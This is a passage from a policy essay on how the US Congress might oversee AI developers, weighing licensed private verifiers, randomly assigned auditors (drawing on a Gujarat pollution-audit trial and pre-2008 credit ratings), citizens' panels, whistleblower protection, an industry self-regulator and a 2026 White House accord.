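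Legislators also need staff who can understand such estimates. Congress had such staff in its Office of Technology Assessment from 1972 until 1995, when a new Republican majority closed it to save about $22 million a year. The office wrote about 750 reports. In some of them, its staff doubted that President Reagan's planned missile defence would work. Asterisk's *AI policy must fail gracefully* recommends restoring or replacing the office. Similar staff would help Congress oversee an AI regulator, but only while the majority tolerated their findings.

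Employees can tell legislators what the regulator has missed. Asterisk supports the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a bipartisan bill that would protect employees who report serious dangers even if no law has been broken. If the Labor Department had not ruled on a retaliation complaint within 180 days, the employee could take it to federal court, so a hostile administration could delay the complaint but not keep it out of court.

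### Citizens' panels

Congress could have randomly chosen citizens hear the evidence and then say how much risk they would accept. Ireland used a citizens' assembly to consider abortion. The assembly, made up of 99 citizens and a chair, recommended much more liberal laws in 2017, and 66% of voters backed repeal of the constitutional ban in a referendum the next year. British Columbia asked 160 citizens to choose a voting system in 2004. Their proposal won 58% of the vote in a referendum but failed because the government had required 60%.

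In both places, consent came from the public vote. The panels worked out a clear proposal on a subject that politicians had found hard to settle. Before Congress voted on a yearly risk ceiling for AI, a panel could consider whether it should be 1 in 10,000 or 1 in 100,000, and how many months of delay each would justify. The experts who briefed the panel would have a lot of influence, so companies and campaigners would probably fight over who was chosen.

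### How licensed verifiers would work

An independent verification organisation is a private body with a government licence that judges whether a developer's safeguards are adequate. Supporters expect such bodies to hire scarce experts at higher salaries than government can pay and to update their tests faster. Wilf-Townsend adds that a verifier could provide some insulation from political pressure now that the Supreme Court lets presidents dismiss the heads of agencies, since a president can't dismiss a private auditor.

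Under the FRONTIER Act, an applicant for a verifier's license would send the Under Secretary a plan describing its tests and methods. The Under Secretary could grant the license only after finding the plan adequate and the applicant independent of the AI industry. Each of the largest developers would hire a verifier, give it access to staff, systems and unedited records, and receive a report at least every six months. The developer would have 14 days to say how it would fix any weakness, and the verifier would have another seven days to say whether that was enough. A verifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to tell the Secretary within 72 hours.

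The Under Secretary would have to revoke a licence if the verifier lost its independence, used obsolete methods or had passed inadequate safeguards. Fathom therefore calls verifiers "accountable for real-world outcomes". But the bill would make them almost immune from lawsuits. Only people who were seriously injured, or representatives of those injured or killed, could sue, and they would need clear and convincing evidence of wilful misconduct. By contrast, investors can sue accountants over a careless audit. Revocation may also be a weak threat, because if there were only two or three verifiers, losing one could leave a developer with nobody to check it.

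The verifiers are also less insulated from the administration than they appear. The Secretary would appoint the Under Secretary without anyone else's approval, and the Under Secretary would control every licence, so a verifier would know that embarrassing the administration could put its licence at risk. As a partial remedy, the bill lets state attorneys general receive the verifiers' reports and sue developers for penalties. But a state's case would have to stop if the federal attorney general sued over the same violation, so an administration friendly to a developer could sue first and settle for a small penalty.

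States are trying weaker versions. Illinois is the first to require yearly outside audits of frontier developers, and Connecticut has a pilot programme for state-approved verifiers. California's SB 813, which did not pass in 2025, would have given some protection from lawsuits to developers certified by a private body. The IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, notes that an early draft of the FRONTIER Act greatly expanded Illinois's idea and added legal protection for verifiers. The version that reached the House would also have overridden state audit rules, leaving little time to compare the state and federal approaches.

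### Who hires the auditor?

Evidence from other industries suggests that auditors' honesty depends heavily on who hires them. The Indian state of Gujarat required many factories to hire an outside auditor to measure their pollution every year. The economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan ran a two-year trial with 473 of these factories. They randomly assigned 233 to a new system, while the others continued to hire and pay their own auditors.

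Under the new system, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a common pool. Other technicians repeated a random fifth of the readings. In the second year, auditors also earned more for accurate reports. Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of factories broke the limit on particles in their smoke, when the true figure was 59%. Auditors in the new system were 80% less likely to pass a factory that broke the limit. The factories they audited cut their pollution by about a fifth of a standard deviation, mostly because the dirtiest ones improved. The trial cannot show which change mattered most, because the researchers introduced several at once.

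Credit rating agencies gave unreliable ratings under an arrangement like Gujarat's old one. Banks that created mortgage securities chose and paid the agencies that rated them, and regulators relied on the ratings when setting banks' capital requirements. The official American inquiry into the 2008 crisis found that Moody's, one of the largest agencies, gave its top rating to about 30 mortgage securities every working day in 2006. Moody's later downgraded 83% of them. Bad forecasts of house prices explain some of this, but agencies also had a reason to be lenient, because a strict one could lose business to a rival.

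| System | Who chooses the checker? | Who pays? | Who rechecks the work? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gujarat, old system | Factory | Factory | Hardly anyone |
| Gujarat, new system | Researchers, at random | Common pool | Technicians, for a fifth of readings |
| Credit ratings before 2008 | Bank selling the security | Same bank | Hardly anyone |
| FRONTIER Act verifiers | Developer, from a licensed list | Developer | Another verifier, if the Under Secretary orders it |

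The FRONTIER Act bans payments that depend on the result of the simpler yearly audit, which checks whether a company follows its own safety plan. It leaves verifiers' conflicts of interest to the Under Secretary's regulations. Congress could copy Gujarat more closely. A yearly fee of $5 million from each of six developers would raise $30 million, three times the budget of the government's own testing body. Six developers would produce about twelve reports a year, so officials could recheck all of them.

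The remedy would work less well for AI than it did for smoke. Two technicians using the same instrument should get similar readings from one chimney, but there is no standard instrument for measuring whether a model would help someone build a weapon. The remedy could also be hard to enact. In 2010 the US Senate voted 64 to 35 for a board that would assign rating agencies to securities. The final law replaced the board with a study, and the Securities and Exchange Commission never adopted the idea.

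### Do verifiers only measure?

In *SCOTUS killed the independent agency. AI governance doesn’t need one*, Fathom's Freedman argues that private verifiers would not exercise government power. He writes that they "only measure and assess", as financial auditors and product-safety laboratories do, while elected and accountable institutions decide how safe is safe enough.

He is right that the bill leaves coercion to the government, because a verifier could not fine a developer or stop a model. But the verifier would have to judge whether safeguards are adequate under the benefit-risk test, and that test leaves open choices that accounting rules settle for an auditor. In the earlier worked example, the same model passed if the verifier counted all its benefits and failed if the verifier counted only the benefits that existing models don't already provide. The Under Secretary could license verifiers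 that took either view, and the developer could choose between them.

Freedman himself wants verifiers to apply risk thresholds that Congress or regulators have set. With those thresholds, his comparison with auditors would mostly hold. The bill doesn't require them, so it passes the choice of acceptable risk from Congress to a private company that voters cannot elect or remove.

### A self-regulator for AI

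Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, proposed a different private body in July 2026. He modelled it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a self-regulator that brokers fund and the Securities and Exchange Commission supervises. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, developers would submit models up to 30 days before release for tests of cyber, biological and deceptive capabilities. Participation would be voluntary at first and later required to release a model in the United States. The White House was reviewing a similar plan that month.

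A single body would stop developers from seeking out a lenient verifier, but it would depend on the whole industry for money. FINRA's public governors must outnumber its industry governors, yet the Council on Foreign Relations warns that the public governors' interests can drift too. The Council would spend AI companies' money on shared testing tools and keep it away from the people who write the safety standards. It also doubts that the public would trust a body that measured only what companies and security agencies fear and ignored jobs and privacy.

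The Cato Institute doubts that such a body would stay private or fast. In 1934 Congress left stock exchanges largely to regulate themselves, with the government ready to step in. By 1975 their failures had led Congress to give the Securities and Exchange Commission much more control over their rules and discipline. A federal appeals court has since found that FINRA probably cannot expel a firm through its fast procedure before the commission reviews the case. Cato thinks an AI version would face the same problem, because loose federal supervision would leave private people with public power, while tight supervision would bring back the delays that the private body was supposed to avoid.

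Cato would instead set up several specialised bodies, each under an agency that already knows the field, and leave it to government to order a model stopped. This would work better for cyberattacks and biological weapons than for escape from human control, with which no existing agency has much experience. Cato acknowledges that developers might seek out the most lenient body, and recommends a common federal minimum.

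### The White House accord

The voluntary pact of 29 September 2026, signed by Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, relies on companies more than any of these proposals do. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes a single page that promises four layers of control: internal monitoring, a team that checks the monitoring, an outside auditor and an independent board committee. President Trump called the pact "morally binding", but Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) finds no formal way to enforce it.

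On 3 December, the companies that signed the accord agreed to hire their auditors by 31 December and to adopt minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). Their board committees will also aim to meet by the January date. Outsiders can check whether a company has met those dates, but they will find it harder to judge the quality of the audits, because each company picks its own auditor and, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* reports, the accord sets no common testing method. This is close to Gujarat's old system, except that Gujarat's auditors had a legal limit to apply.

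The accord could still matter in court. Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026) points out that voluntary commitments can gradually shape what counts as reasonable conduct, even for companies that never signed. The Federal Trade Commission might also treat a broken public promise as deception, but the president can now dismiss its members. Voters elected the president who signed the accord, but not the company directors who will decide what it means, and Congress never voted on it.

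### Which combination covers most gaps?

No one safeguard covers every condition, so Congress would need several. The table matches each condition with the measures that help most.

| Condition | Most useful measures | What remains unsolved |
|---|---|---|
| Clear goal | A vote on a yearly risk limit, after a citizens' panel | Legislators may refuse to choose a number |
| Checkable results | Verifiers assigned at random, rechecks, protection for whistleblowers | Nobody can observe the chance of a catastrophe directly |
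| Settled preferences | A vote every few years to renew the limit | A new majority may still abandon it |
| Tools that work | Verification, which can expose weak safeguards | Verifiers cannot supply better ones |
| No big choices about who gains and loses | A vote of Congress on long suspensions | Officials still decide short ones |
| Commitment problem | Published reasons, state enforcement, court orders | A president can appoint lenient officials |
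| Oversight by legislators | Technical staff who work for Congress | A majority can close the office |

Most of these measures improve the quality of regulation. Consent comes from the votes on the limit, its renewal and long suspensions, and Congress can avoid those votes by writing a vague mandate. The other measures also work better once a limit exists, because verifiers can measure against it, judges can enforce it, and voters can tell when a president has ignored it.

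Congress could adopt some of these measures before agreeing on a numerical risk limit. Randomly assigning verifiers, protecting whistleblowers, and hiring technical staff would all produce information without giving anyone the power to stop a model. But if verifiers must also judge whether safety is adequate, Congress has to set the limit first, or the verifiers will choose it.
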